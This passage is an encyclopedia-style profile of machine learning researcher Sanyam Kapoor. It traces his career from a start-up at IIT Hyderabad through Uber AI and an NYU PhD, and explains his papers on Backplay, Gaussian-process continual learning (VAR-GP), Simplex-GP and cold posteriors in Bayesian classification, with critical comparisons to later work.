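# Sanyam Kapoor: career and research in Bayesian machine learning

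## Who is Sanyam Kapoor, and how did he come to machine learning research?

Sanyam Kapoor is a machine learning researcher known for work on uncertainty: how a neural network or a language model can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Most of his papers take a Bayesian approach, in which one keeps probabilities over many possible models of the data instead of settling on a single one. He took a PhD in data science at New York University (NYU) in 2025 and then joined the chip company NVIDIA as a research scientist. (Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researcher on AI policy, is someone else.)

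### Hyderabad, Bengaluru, New York

Kapoor came to research after co-founding a start-up. His CV lists a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Hyderabad from August 2012 to May 2016, and a role as co-founder of StoryXpress, a video company, from May 2013 to August 2016. The company grew out of a course project, a mobile app that turned a series of pictures into a video. According to The Hans India's *Story of StoryXpress* (2014), the students turned this into a website where businesses could make their own promotional videos, and had run it on less than 10,000 rupees. The New Indian Express's *IIT-H Students' Start-up* (2015) reported that videos cost as little as five US dollars and named four founders: Ankit Mishra, Mudit Tanwani, Kapoor and Chinmay Jindal. Kapoor and Jindal were in their first year when it began.

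Kapoor designed the company's video engine, which used OpenGL, a standard programming interface for drawing graphics. Wellfound's later listing, *People at StoryXpress*, includes only Mishra and Jindal as founders, but Kapoor had left by then, and the 2015 newspaper account supports his claim to have been a founder.

His next job was also in software engineering, at Headout, a company in Bengaluru, from December 2016 to July 2017. He led the work on internal tools for developers and, by his own account, cut the downtime from deployments and rollbacks by 99%.

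Kapoor came to machine learning research through a master's in computer science at NYU, which he started in September 2017 under Joan Bruna. In his master's thesis, *Leveraging Communication for Efficient Sampling* (Kapoor, 2019), he thanks Bruna for "getting me started with research".

He spent the summer of 2018, between the two years of the degree, as a software engineering intern at Google in Sunnyvale, California, working on a system for searching computer code with ordinary sentences. Keyword search finds a function only if the searcher guesses a word that occurs in it or in its comments. GitHub's *Towards Natural Language Semantic Code Search* (2018) describes a way round this. One network learns to summarise Python functions by predicting the short description that programmers write at the top of each. Another learns to turn phrases into vectors (lists of numbers). GitHub's researchers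 then retrain the part of the first network that processes code until its vector for a function is close to the vector for that function's description. A search turns the query into a vector and finds the functions with the nearest vectors. The query "ping REST api and return results" returned reasonable functions that shared no keyword with it, though queries unlike a programmer's description may get poor results.

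Kapoor's job was to move a model of this kind to Kubeflow, an open-source platform for running machine learning on clusters of computers. Husain and Lewi (2018) thank him for the port in the slides of their talk *Natural Language Code Search With Kubeflow*, given at the KubeCon conference that December. His CV entry mentions KubeCon, but the speakers were Hamel Husain of GitHub and Jeremy Lewi of Google. Their theme was that the model is a small part of the work. The prototype took two weeks and the public demonstration another three months, and computing vectors for the Python functions in the Kubeflow version took 347 processor-hours. Kapoor's work on the port was closer to his earlier work at Headout than to what he was starting at NYU.

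### Backplay

His first two research papers, both from July 2018, are on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Learning is hard when rewards are rare. An agent in a maze, for example, may get no reward until it finds the exit by chance, and an untrained agent can wander for a very long time before that.

*Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) shortens the search with a single demonstration, which passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and ends at the goal. At first, every training episode starts from a state drawn at random from the last few. The agent is so near the goal that it soon finds the reward by chance and learns what to do from there. After a set number of training rounds, the window of starting states moves back, and the agent only has to reach states it has already learned to handle. By the end,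 every episode starts from s₀, as in the real task.

The method needs only the demonstrator's states, so the agent never copies the demonstrator's moves and can outperform the demonstrator. But the experimenter must be able to reset the environment to any chosen state, which is easy in a computer game and much harder with a physical robot.

There is a mathematical argument for why this should work. In it, an agent moves through a network of points where the greatest distance is M steps, and α is its chance of getting one step closer to the goal on any move. Ordinary training needs at least on the order of M·α^(−M/2) samples. Moving the start back m steps at a time needs on the order of (M²/m)·α^(−m). Since α is below 1, the exponent matters most, and it changes from half the greatest distance to the length of one backward step. The proof assumes that a state's value depends only on its distance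 from the goal, and that the next change in this distance depends only on the current distance. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are relatively strong.

The first experiment used 100 random mazes on a 24-by-24 grid. The comparisons were ordinary training, training from random points along the demonstration without moving the starting point backward, and an earlier method by Carlos Florensa and colleagues that picks starting points by random walks out from the goal. Each cell below gives the percentage of mazes solved by the shortest path after 2,000 training rounds, then the percentage solved within five steps of it.

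| Training method | Demonstration optimal | Demonstration 5 steps too long | Demonstration 10 steps too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backplay | 31 / 100 | 37 / 94 | 54 / 99 |
| Random points on the demonstration | 27 / 91 | 51 / 98 | 49 / 98 |
| Random walks from the goal | 20 / 51 | 48 / 77 | 49 / 69 |

Ordinary training solved none of the mazes. But Backplay does not clearly beat random starting points, and in the middle column it does worse. Resnick and colleagues accept that moving the starting point backward helped only with speed in the mazes. With optimal demonstrations, Backplay had a very high success rate by round 1,800, while random starts took until about round 3,000. Backplay's improvement with *worse* demonstrations may be an artefact, because all the demonstrations had the same length, so a more wasteful one meant a maze with a shorter best path. No method produced an agent that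 could solve mazes outside its training set.

The better evidence comes from Pommerman, a game in which four players lay bombs on an 11-by-11 board and the last survivor wins. The opponents were three copies of the program that had won a competition that June, and the same program supplied the demonstrations. With a reward only for winning or losing, Backplay agents learned to beat these opponents when they trained on the winner's games, while the other two training methods struggled. One reason they struggled is that a bomb can also kill the player who laid it, so an ordinary agent learns not to lay bombs, which makes winning very hard.

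After training on 100 boards, the Backplay agent won 416 of 1,000 games (41.6%) on ten new ones. Four equally good players would each win about 20%, allowing for ties, so the agent won about twice as often as an equal player would. Its win rate varied widely, from 85.3% on the best board to 18.3% on the worst.

Backplay can also hurt training. If the demonstration leads away from a much better route, the agent spends its early training in the wrong part of the map, and Resnick and colleagues expect ordinary training to do better. If the task starts from a different random place each time, one demonstration covers too little of the map to help. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen independently used a similar method that summer on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

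Kapoor is the third of six authors on the Backplay paper. Cinjon Resnick and Roberta Raileanu, the first two, contributed equally, so Kapoor was a contributor rather than the lead. Alexander Peysakhovich, Kyunghyun Cho and Bruna follow him. Backplay appeared at a 2019 AAAI workshop on reinforcement learning in games.

### The multi-agent report

Kapoor was the sole author of the other paper from that July, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, 2018), which reviews the problems that arise when several agents learn in the same environment. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and so does the difficulty of learning from them. In a simple case with two actions per agent, the chance that a single sample moves learning in the right direction halves with each added agent. In many games, no deterministic policy is safe. In rock, paper, scissors, for example,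 the best strategy is to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. When a team wins, it is hard to tell which agent was responsible, and one agent may stop exploring because its attempts disturb a partner that already plays well. The usual theory also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next one, but even simple tasks can break that assumption.

Kapoor favours an approach in which each agent acts on its own observations, while a central "critic" with access to more information helps train them all. For instance, the critic can compare the value of the team's actions with the average value across the actions one agent could have taken, holding its teammates' actions fixed. This gives each agent a reward signal for its own contribution.

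He was building agents of this kind for the two-against-two version of Pommerman, with a design inspired by a published system called QMIX. Analysis of their behaviour was still in progress and the report contains no new result, so it is best read as a student's clear survey of a field.

### The master's thesis

By the time he finished the degree in May 2019, he had moved towards probability. According to the NYU Center for Data Science's profile of him, his thesis was on using communication for efficient Monte Carlo sampling. Sampling from a distribution means drawing points from it so that likely regions turn up often. In practice, one can often compute the probability density at a given point only up to an unknown constant factor, and has to find the likely regions by moving from point to point.

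Kapoor starts from a standard method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current point as a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys correspond to the peaks of a probability distribution. The ball gets a fresh random push at each step. It explores one valley well but very rarely gets a push hard enough to reach the next. Kapoor tried the method on a distribution with two peaks ten units apart. After 5,000 steps the chain of samples was still at one peak, but the usual diagnostic plots looked as though it had converged, so someone who didn't already know about the second peak would have had no reason to look for it.

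Running many chains at once helps, but they share no information, and several may end up in the same place. Kapoor compares this with Stein variational gradient descent, a method that Qiang Liu and Dilin Wang published in 2016, which moves a whole set of N points together. Point xᵢ moves in the direction

(1/N) Σⱼ [ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ∇log p(xⱼ) + ∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ]

where p is the target distribution, k measures how close two points are, and both gradients are with respect to xⱼ. The first term pulls the points towards likely regions and the second pushes them away from each other. This repulsion is the "communication" of the title. Fifty points found both peaks, and 300 points covered a distribution with 25. On the two-peak problem the samples also matched the true distribution more closely than those from one Hamiltonian chain or from ten in parallel. But each step compares every point with every other,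 so the cost grows with the square of their number. The tests were all on two-dimensional toy problems, and Kapoor leaves open whether higher dimensions would need many more points.

Kapoor's own proposal was to train a neural network to produce such samples directly, without the slow simulation, but it did not work. A plain network, trained with an existing technique, collapsed onto a few of the peaks. He then tried a graph neural network, in which the points pass messages to each other, hoping it could learn the communication that k supplies by a fixed formula. It trained stably but also collapsed. He concluded that the networks need more built-in structure.

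### Prior and posterior, Gaussian processes, calibration

Bayesian inference is the thesis's concrete example of why anyone needs to sample, and it is the foundation of nearly everything Kapoor published after he joined Uber as an AI resident in August 2019. One starts with a *prior*, the probabilities assigned to possible models before seeing the data. The data then turn it into a *posterior*, the probabilities after seeing them, by Bayes' rule:

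p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Here θ stands for a model's parameters and D for the data. The likelihood, p(D | θ), measures how well that model accounts for the data.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, where the biased coin lands heads 80% of the time. After one toss lands heads, the probability that the coin is biased rises from 50% to about 62%. The prediction for the next toss is the average of the two coins' chances of heads, weighted by the posterior, which gives about 68%, rather than the prediction of whichever coin is more likely. With two candidate coins this is simple arithmetic. But a neural network can have millions of parameters, and p(D) then requires a sum over every possible setting of them, which nobody can compute, so researchers are interested in sampling and other approximations.

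A *Gaussian process* applies the same idea to whole functions. It is a probability distribution over functions that gives each prediction a mean and a variance. A formula called the kernel (the k of the thesis is one) sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, usually more strongly the nearer the inputs are. The variance, which measures the model's uncertainty, is therefore small near the observed data and, far from it, grows back to its value before any data were observed. The drawback is that exact computation with n data points takes time proportional to n³, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long.

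*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is correct. If a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence and six are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. (Judging a real model would take hundreds of answers.) Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. If a model gave every answer 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

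## What did he do at Uber AI with Theofanis Karaletsos and Thang Bui?

Kapoor was an AI resident at Uber in San Francisco from August 2019 to July 2020, on a programme that he says accepted fewer than 1% of applicants. He lists his subject there as approximate Bayesian inference on his CV. His two main collaborators were Theofanis Karaletsos and Thang Bui. Karaletsos had helped to create Pyro, Uber's open-source language for writing probabilistic models. Bui had been at the University of Cambridge, where Bui, Nguyen and Turner (2017) developed a way to update a Gaussian process as new data arrive, in *Streaming Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*.

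Kapoor was also the fourth of seven authors on a 2019 workshop paper led by Theodore Moskovitz. The paper used hypergradient descent, which tunes an optimiser's own settings by gradient steps, to learn a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales each step of a network's training. This method improved standard optimisers on image classification and reinforcement learning with little extra computation.

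The year's main product was VAR-GP, a method that Kapoor, Karaletsos and Bui (2021) describe in *Variational Auto-Regressive Gaussian Processes for Continual Learning*. They posted the paper in June 2020, three months before Kapoor began his PhD. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a workshop poster in 2020 and as a full paper in 2021.

### Learning without the old data

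*Continual learning* means learning tasks one after another without access to data from earlier tasks, perhaps because storage is limited or the data are private. Neural networks are bad at it. In an experiment in *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (2025), a network learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 8 and 9. Afterwards it classified about 20% of all ten digits correctly, roughly what one would expect if it could recognise only the last two. The same network reached 98% when it trained on all the digits together.

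This loss of performance on old tasks is called *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because training on the new task changes the same weights that stored the old one, and nothing in the new data penalises doing worse on the old task. The problem is still open, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) calls it a fundamental challenge.

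Bayes' rule offers a way out, at least on paper. The posterior after the old tasks becomes the prior for the next one:

p(f | D₁, …, D_t) ∝ p(D_t | f) · p(f | D₁, …, D_{t−1})

Here f is the function to learn and D_t is the data for task t. The old data appear only through the old posterior, so someone who has the exact posterior can discard the data without losing information. For some simple regression models, learning in stages gives exactly the same answer as learning from all the data at once. For most models, though, the posterior is only an approximation. Each approximation becomes the prior for the next task, so errors can accumulate.

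Exact inference in a Gaussian process requires computation that grows with the cube of the dataset size, and it needs all the old data. The usual remedy for both problems is *inducing points*, a small set of inputs whose function values stand in for the large dataset. With N data points and M inducing points, the main computation falls from the order of N³ operations to N·M². In one of the VAR-GP experiments, each task had about 10,000 training images and 60 inducing points, which reduces 10¹² operations to 3.6 × 10⁷. The set of inducing points is also small enough to carry from task to task.

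### How VAR-GP works

On the first task, VAR-GP is a standard Gaussian process with inducing points. The points start as copies of training images. Training then moves them around, and also learns a Gaussian distribution over the function's values at those points and a distribution over the kernel's settings, θ. These settings control the scale of the function and how quickly the correlation between two inputs fades with distance. (To classify digits, the method uses ten separate Gaussian processes, one for each digit, and picks the digit with the highest probability.)

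When a new task arrives, VAR-GP freezes the old inducing points and adds a fresh set, which starts from the new task's images. It then has to learn the function's values at the new points, u_t. VAR-GP makes their distribution depend on the values at all the old points, u_old:

q(u_t | u_old, θ) = N(A u_old + m, Σ), where A = K_new,old · K_old,old⁻¹

K_new,old contains the kernel's covariances between new and old points, and K_old,old contains those among the old points. A u_old is therefore the Gaussian process's prediction at the new points from the old ones alone. The correction m and the covariance Σ come from the new data. In an auto-regressive model, each item in a sequence depends on the earlier ones.

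Suppose one old point and one new point each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. If the function's value at the old point is 2, the predicted mean at the new point is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the new data lead to a learned correction of 0.3, the mean becomes 1.3. This mean still depends on the old value, so if the old value had been 1, the new mean would be 0.8.

To find the correction, training maximises an objective with three terms:

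E[log p(y_t | f)] − β · KL[q_t(θ) ‖ q_{t−1}(θ)] − E[KL[q(u_t | u_old, θ) ‖ p(u_t | u_old, θ)]]

The first term rewards a good fit to the new labels, y_t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. So the second term penalises changes to the kernel's settings since the last task, and the third penalises values at the new points that differ from the predictions made from the old points.

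In the example, given the old point, the variance at the new one is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. If training leaves that variance unchanged, a correction of 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3² / (2 × 0.75) = 0.06, so it is worth making if it makes the new data at least 6% more probable. A correction of 3 adds a penalty of 6, so it would have to make the data about 400 times more probable.

Strict Bayesian updating sets β to 1. Kapoor and colleagues instead searched for a good value between 1 and 10, and chose 10, the top of the range, on one benchmark and 1.64 on the other. A β of 10 penalizes changes to the kernel's settings ten times as heavily as Bayes' rule would, so VAR-GP's success on that benchmark is partly due to tuning as well as to the Bayesian principle.

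The method's form for the new values matches the one produced by expectation propagation, an older technique that approximates the contribution of each data point in turn. With two tasks, the method is equivalent to one that Shi, Titsias and Mnih published in 2020 for a single fixed dataset, in which a second set of inducing points accounts for whatever the first set explains poorly. Kapoor and colleagues extended that idea to a sequence of tasks.

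### The experiments

Both benchmarks use MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. *Split MNIST* presents the digits in five pairs, as above. *Permuted MNIST* has ten tasks, each with all ten digits. Every task after the first shuffles the pixels in its own fixed way. VAR-GP used 60 inducing points per task on Split MNIST and 100 on Permuted MNIST.

The main competing method was variational continual learning (VCL), which keeps a probability distribution over a neural network's weights and uses the posterior from one task as the prior for the next. Some versions also keep a *coreset*, a small store of real examples from old tasks. Bui had co-authored *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019), which raised VCL's scores largely by training for much longer.

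The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, as a mean over five trials. The last three rows are ablations, in which Kapoor and colleagues changed one part of VAR-GP to see how much it mattered.

| Method | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| VAR-GP | 90.57 | 97.20 |
| Best VCL with a coreset | 81.90 | 95.43 |
| Best VCL without a coreset | 19.91 | 94.31 |
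| VAR-GP, new values not conditioned on old ones | 78.64 | 96.31 |
| VAR-GP, one set of inducing points instead of a set per task | 39.31 | 46.02 |
| VAR-GP, point estimates of the kernel's settings | 10.09 | 10.07 |

VAR-GP scored highest on both benchmarks, by almost nine points on Split MNIST. On Permuted MNIST it led by 1.8 points, which is still well outside the variation between trials. The paper's text implies a lead of 2.1 points because it gives the best VCL result as 95.06%, but the table also lists a version with a smaller coreset at 95.43%.

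The comparison between VAR-GP and VCL on Split MNIST is partly a comparison of what each method keeps from earlier tasks. Without a coreset, VCL forgot nearly everything but the last pair of digits. VAR-GP has no coreset, but its inducing points start as real training images and serve a similar purpose. Kapoor and colleagues describe them as an automatic way of selecting data.

In the ablations, conditioning the new values on the old ones, the idea in the method's name, adds 12 points on Split MNIST. Without it, VAR-GP would have scored below the best VCL result. On Permuted MNIST it adds less than one point. Using point estimates for the kernel's settings has a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. One likely reason is that the old inducing points only make sense with the kernel that produced them, so changing the kernel to suit a new task spoils their summary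 of the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the difference to the method's uncertainty about these settings. But the ablation also removed the penalty for changing them, so it can't separate the benefit of uncertainty from the benefit of keeping the kernel stable.

They also measured how confident the models were, using the entropy of the predictions (high when a model spreads its probability over many digits). On Permuted MNIST, VCL tended to be overconfident about tasks it had not yet seen, while VAR-GP was more uncertain about them. They tried to make VAR-GP more powerful by passing images through a neural network before the kernel, but accuracy on Split MNIST then fell much faster from task to task. The network's weights had only point estimates, so they lacked the protection that the kernel's settings had.

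The paper reports 98.9% on Split MNIST for Synaptic Intelligence, a 2017 method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. This is well above VAR-GP's score, but it comes from an easier "multi-head" test, in which the model is told which pair of digits an image belongs to and only has to choose between the two. VAR-GP had a single head and had to choose among all ten digits, which lowers the chance of a correct guess from one in two to one in ten.

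The number of heads makes a very large difference to the score. Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference*, list a method called FROMP at 99.0% with multiple heads and 35.3% with one. In *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation*, Synaptic Intelligence got about 21% when the choice was among all ten digits, hardly better than a network with no protection against forgetting. A single head is standard on Permuted MNIST, so Synaptic Intelligence's 86.0% there is a fair comparison, and VAR-GP scored 11 points higher.

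### The cubic cost, and what came after

VAR-GP's main weakness is that it never discards an inducing point, so the number of points grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The computation needed for inference grows with the cube of the number of points. At 60 points per task, there are 300 after five tasks and 3,000 after fifty, which requires about a thousand times as much computation. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to a moderate number of tasks. They suggest compressing the points after training but leave that as an open problem.

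Later researchers have mostly used VAR-GP as a strong baseline while trying to avoid its heavy computation. Rudner and colleagues went back to neural networks but penalised changes in the network's predictions at stored examples, rather than changes in its weights. They got 92.87% on single-head Split MNIST, about two points more than VAR-GP. On Permuted MNIST they got 95.76%, less than VAR-GP, and needed a larger network to reach 97.50%. Their method has a clearer advantage in scaling, because its computation grows only linearly with the number of stored examples. They ran it on a sequence of fifty handwritten character recognition tasks and doubted that VAR-GP could handle one that long.

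In *Memory-Based Dual Gaussian Processes for Sequential Learning*, Chang, Verma and colleagues (2023) stayed with Gaussian processes. They hold the number of inducing points fixed and also store some real past examples, favouring unusual ones. Their method reached 90.9% on Split MNIST against 90.5% for VAR-GP, which is effectively a tie because VAR-GP's result varied by about a point between runs, but the computation their method needs grows linearly. They also report that Bui's 2017 streaming method reached only 20.0% on this benchmark, so the Uber paper was a large advance on his earlier method. A standard Gaussian process with full access to old data reached 96.2%, so VAR-GP had closed most of the gap.

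VAR-GP adds the same number of inducing points for each task. Pescador-Barrios, Filippi and van der Wilk (2024) object in *Adjusting Model Size in Continual Gaussian Processes* that this may be too few for one batch of data and more than another needs. Their method adds points until the approximation is close enough to the best one available. With a single setting, it used an average of 57 points on one dataset and 1,904 on another, which is good evidence that no fixed number suits every dataset. However, they tested only regression and did not run VAR-GP.

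*The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), an overview of the field, includes VAR-GP among the Gaussian process methods, but VAR-GP's accuracy no longer stands out. In the 2025 experiments in which Synaptic Intelligence scored 21%, the best methods of the kind Rudner and colleagues introduced reached 92% with a plain network and 97% with a convolutional one, a design suited to images. Experience replay, which keeps some old examples and trains on them again, scored 90.5% and 96.7%. The comparison with VAR-GP is rough because the amount of stored data may differ, but experience replay, a much simpler method, reached about the same accuracy on Split MNIST.

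## What did he work on during his PhD with Andrew Gordon Wilson?

Kapoor did his PhD in data science at NYU's Center for Data Science from September 2020 to May 2025, on a fellowship from the center. His adviser, Andrew Gordon Wilson, is a professor at both the center and NYU's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, which is probably why some accounts place Kapoor at Courant. Wilson says his group aims to understand the foundations of generalization, learning and decision making in order to build practical methods. The title of Kapoor's dissertation isn't in his CV, Wilson's CV or the center's profile of Kapoor.

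He wrote most of his papers from these years with other members of the group. Marc Finzi, Wesley Maddox and Pavel Izmailov were PhD students who had started in 2017, Micah Goldblum was a postdoctoral fellow from 2021 to 2024, and Sanae Lotfi started and finished her PhD in the same months as Kapoor. Shikai Qiu joined in 2022.

He also did summer internships at Amazon in 2021, Netflix in 2022 and NVIDIA in 2024. At Amazon in Berlin, he worked on tuning XGBoost, a popular program for making predictions from tables of data. In *A Simple and Fast Baseline for Tuning Large XGBoost Models*, Kapoor and Perrone (2021) found that one can look for good settings on random subsets of the data, which saves a lot of time on datasets of 15 to 70 gigabytes. At Netflix, he worked on probabilistic recommender systems, but none of the papers on his CV cover that subject.

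### Gaussian processes on a lattice

VAR-GP, his method from Uber, kept computation down by using few inducing points. Wilson's group had a way of using a great many. In structured kernel interpolation (SKI), which Wilson and Nickisch published in 2015, the inducing points form a regular grid, and the covariance matrix K of the data becomes

K ≈ W · K_grid · Wᵀ

Modern solvers only need to multiply K by vectors repeatedly, not invert it. Each exact multiplication takes on the order of n² operations for n data points. SKI does the multiplication in three faster steps. It spreads each data point's value over the corners of the surrounding grid cell (Wᵀ), applies the kernel between grid points, where the regular spacing saves most of the computation, and interpolates back to the data (W).

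SKI is impractical beyond about five dimensions because a grid cell in d dimensions has 2^d corners. A square has four and a cube eight, but a cell has 1,024 in ten dimensions and about a million in twenty. In *SKIing on Simplices* (2021), Kapoor, Finzi and colleagues replaced these cells with simplices, the family of shapes that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron. A simplex has only d + 1 corners, so 11 in ten dimensions and 21 in twenty. Kapoor and Finzi share first authorship.

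They took the lattice from image processing. A bilateral filter blurs a photograph while keeping its edges sharp. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the others, giving less weight to pixels that are further away in position or colour. The filter computes the same sum as multiplying by the covariance matrix of a Gaussian process with the most common kernel. In 2010, Adams and colleagues found a fast way to compute this sum on a permutohedral lattice, in three stages ("splat", "blur" and "slice") that correspond exactly to Wᵀ, K_grid and W. Kapoor and Finzi's group extended the method to other kernels and found a way to use the same lattice to compute the gradients needed to learn the kernel's settings.

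The number of operations per multiplication falls from order n·2^d to order n·d². In twenty dimensions, ignoring constants, that means 400 operations per data point instead of about a million. The method, Simplex-GP, also stores only the lattice points that border a data point. For a dataset of household electricity use with 2,049,280 data points in 11 dimensions, it needed about a million lattice points, 4% of the worst case. On the largest datasets, its multiplications were up to ten times faster than those of a highly optimised exact method.

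Accuracy was more mixed. The table shows the error on test data, scaled so that always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. SKIP is an earlier extension of SKI to higher dimensions.

| Dataset (dimensions) | Exact | 512 inducing points | SKIP | Simplex-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity (11) | 0.054 | 0.067 | out of memory | 0.079 |
| Precipitation (3) | 0.937 | 1.033 | 1.032 | 0.939 |
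| KEGG (20) | 0.083 | 0.380 | 0.487 | 0.095 |
| Protein (9) | 0.511 | 0.579 | 0.817 | 0.571 |
| Elevators (17) | 0.399 | 0.356 | 0.447 | 0.510 |

Simplex-GP comes close to the exact result on KEGG, where the other two approximations do badly, but it is the worst method on Elevators. Elevators is small and its data points are spread out, so the lattice had 69% of the worst-case number of points and there was little to gain from using it.

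Simplex-GP had a worse likelihood than the method with 512 inducing points on three of the five datasets. This is a weakness because likelihood takes a model's stated uncertainty into account as well as its predictions, and uncertainty is the main reason to use a Gaussian process. The solver may be part of the problem. Kapoor and colleagues note that the usual stopping tolerance is fine for prediction error but less so for likelihood, and that it can make training unstable. A stricter tolerance raised the time for one pass through the electricity data from 450–600 seconds to 2,000–4,000. A randomised stopping rule, which Andres Potapczynski and others in the group had just developed, reduced it to 950–1,200. Kapoor and colleagues recommend Simplex-GP for datasets with more than 100,000 points and between about 3 and 20 dimensions.

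### How sure should a classifier be of its training labels?

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the data itself, such as wrong or ambiguous labels. In Gaussian process regression, researchers set it directly with a noise variance. With a high variance, the model treats the scatter as noise and fits a smooth curve through the middle, while a low variance makes the curve pass through nearly every point. Bayesian neural networks that classify images have no such setting, so a researcher who knows the labels are clean has no obvious way to include that knowledge in the model.

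In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), Kapoor, Maddox and Izmailov, who share first authorship, and their colleagues worked out what the standard model assumes by default. They used the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities that works like a tally. Each class starts with some count, each observed label adds one to its class, and the expected probability of a class is its share of the total. The standard model in effect starts every class at 1. With 100 classes, an image's observed label then has 2 counts out of 101, so the model is only about 2% confident in that label, even though the label is almost certainly right.

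One way to increase this is to *temper* the likelihood by raising it to a power 1/T, which is like seeing each label 1/T times. At T = 0.01, the label has 101 counts out of 200, or 50.5%. The other way is to start every class at a small number α instead of 1. With α = 0.01, one observation gives 1.01 out of 2, which is also 50.5%. Kapoor and his coauthors call this the noisy Dirichlet model, and adapted it from earlier work on Gaussian processes. It changes the prior rather than the likelihood, so that the prior favours networks that are confident about *some* class on each training image.

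These percentages assume that the prior over the network's weights favours no particular class probabilities. A real network's prior does favour some, in ways nobody understands well, so the true confidence could be higher or lower.

The paper was part of an ongoing debate. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks predict better with a "cold" posterior, one with T below 1, and that at T = 1 they can do worse than ordinary training. This was awkward for Bayesians because Bayes' rule prescribes T = 1. In 2021, Izmailov and others reran the examples with a much more exact sampler. The effect disappeared in every example when they turned off data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly flipped or cropped copies of each image.

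Kapoor and colleagues explain why augmentation would matter. The usual samplers move in small steps, and at each step they see one random variant of each image. If there are K possible variants t₁(x), …, t_K(x), the distribution they settle on is

p(θ) · ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ))^(1/K)

so the K variants share one observation between them. If the network's outputs on the variants were unrelated, the original image would count as only 1/K of an observation. With ten such variants, the 2% above would drop to 1.1%. Augmentation looks like extra data, but here it makes the model *less* sure of its labels, and a cold posterior undoes the damage. (If all the variants were identical, their shares would add back up to one full observation and there would be nothing to undo. Real variants are somewhere in between.)

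They tested this with a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The standard likelihood did best at T = 0.001. The noisy Dirichlet model, with α at one millionth, did about equally well at every temperature and was near its best at T = 1. The best temperature also depended on the augmentation. Simple flips, with two variants per image, worked best at T = 1. Crops, with around 100 variants, needed T between 0.01 and 0.1, and AugMix, a very diverse set of distortions, needed 0.0001 or less. This pattern would be hard to explain if augmentation had nothing to do with the effect.

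When they deliberately corrupted some of the labels, both tempering and the noisy Dirichlet model beat the standard likelihood at every level of noise. But the best T and α changed with the amount of noise, so the noisy Dirichlet model removes the need for tempering but α still has to be tuned. Its advantage is that α has a clear meaning within an ordinary Bayesian model. The experiments used a Gaussian approximation to the noisy Dirichlet model because the exact version was numerically less stable.

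Others have explained cold posteriors differently:

- **Bad priors.** Wenzel and colleagues, among others, suspected the standard Gaussian prior on the weights. However, Fortuin and colleagues tried heavier-tailed and correlated priors on convolutional networks with augmentation, and the effect remained.
- **Curated data.** Aitchison pointed out that benchmark builders often keep only the images on which several people agree. If H labellers must agree, the right likelihood is the usual one raised to the power H, which is a form of tempering.
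- **No single cause.** Noci and colleagues produced the effect without augmentation, for example by training on a small part of the dataset.
- **The wrong fix.** Nabarro and colleagues built a proper likelihood for augmented data, by averaging the network's outputs over the variants, and still found that cold posteriors did better.

Nabarro's result is the most awkward for Kapoor's group, because if augmentation causes the problem, treating it properly should fix it. Kapoor's group answers that a valid likelihood can still poorly describe how the labels were produced, because nobody labels an image by looking at all its distorted copies. They reply to Noci that all the proposed causes work through aleatoric uncertainty. That may be right, but almost anything that changes a model's confidence in its training labels would count as working this way, so it is hard to see what could refute the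 claim. The narrower claim that augmentation is responsible for most of the published cases has much better support.

### Priors from other tasks, and priors on functions

Three more papers from these years are about putting more knowledge into a network's prior. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022) turns what a network learned on one task into a prior for the next, whereas the usual practice is just to start training from the old weights. This improved performance on the new task with or without full Bayesian inference. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum were joint first authors, and Kapoor was fourth.

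He wrote the other two with Qiu and Tim Rudner, whose earlier continual learning method had narrowly beaten VAR-GP on Split MNIST. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, add a term to training that expresses preferences about a network's predictions as well as its weights. They report well-calibrated uncertainty and near-perfect detection of unfamiliar kinds of input. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023), on which Qiu, Rudner and Kapoor share first authorship, starts from the fact that the most probable weights generally don't give the most probable function. They found both benefits and drawbacks to looking for the most probable function instead.

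### Compressing a network to prove that it generalizes

A *generalization bound* is a proved upper limit on a model's error on new data. For a long time, bounds for neural networks were vacuous, which means they allowed an error as bad as guessing or worse. This was because classical bounds depend on everything a model *could* learn, and a large network can memorise even random labels.

One way out is to ask how short a description the trained network has. Before seeing the data, fix a code for writing down networks, and let P(h) be the prior that gives a network h a probability of 2 to the minus its code length. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

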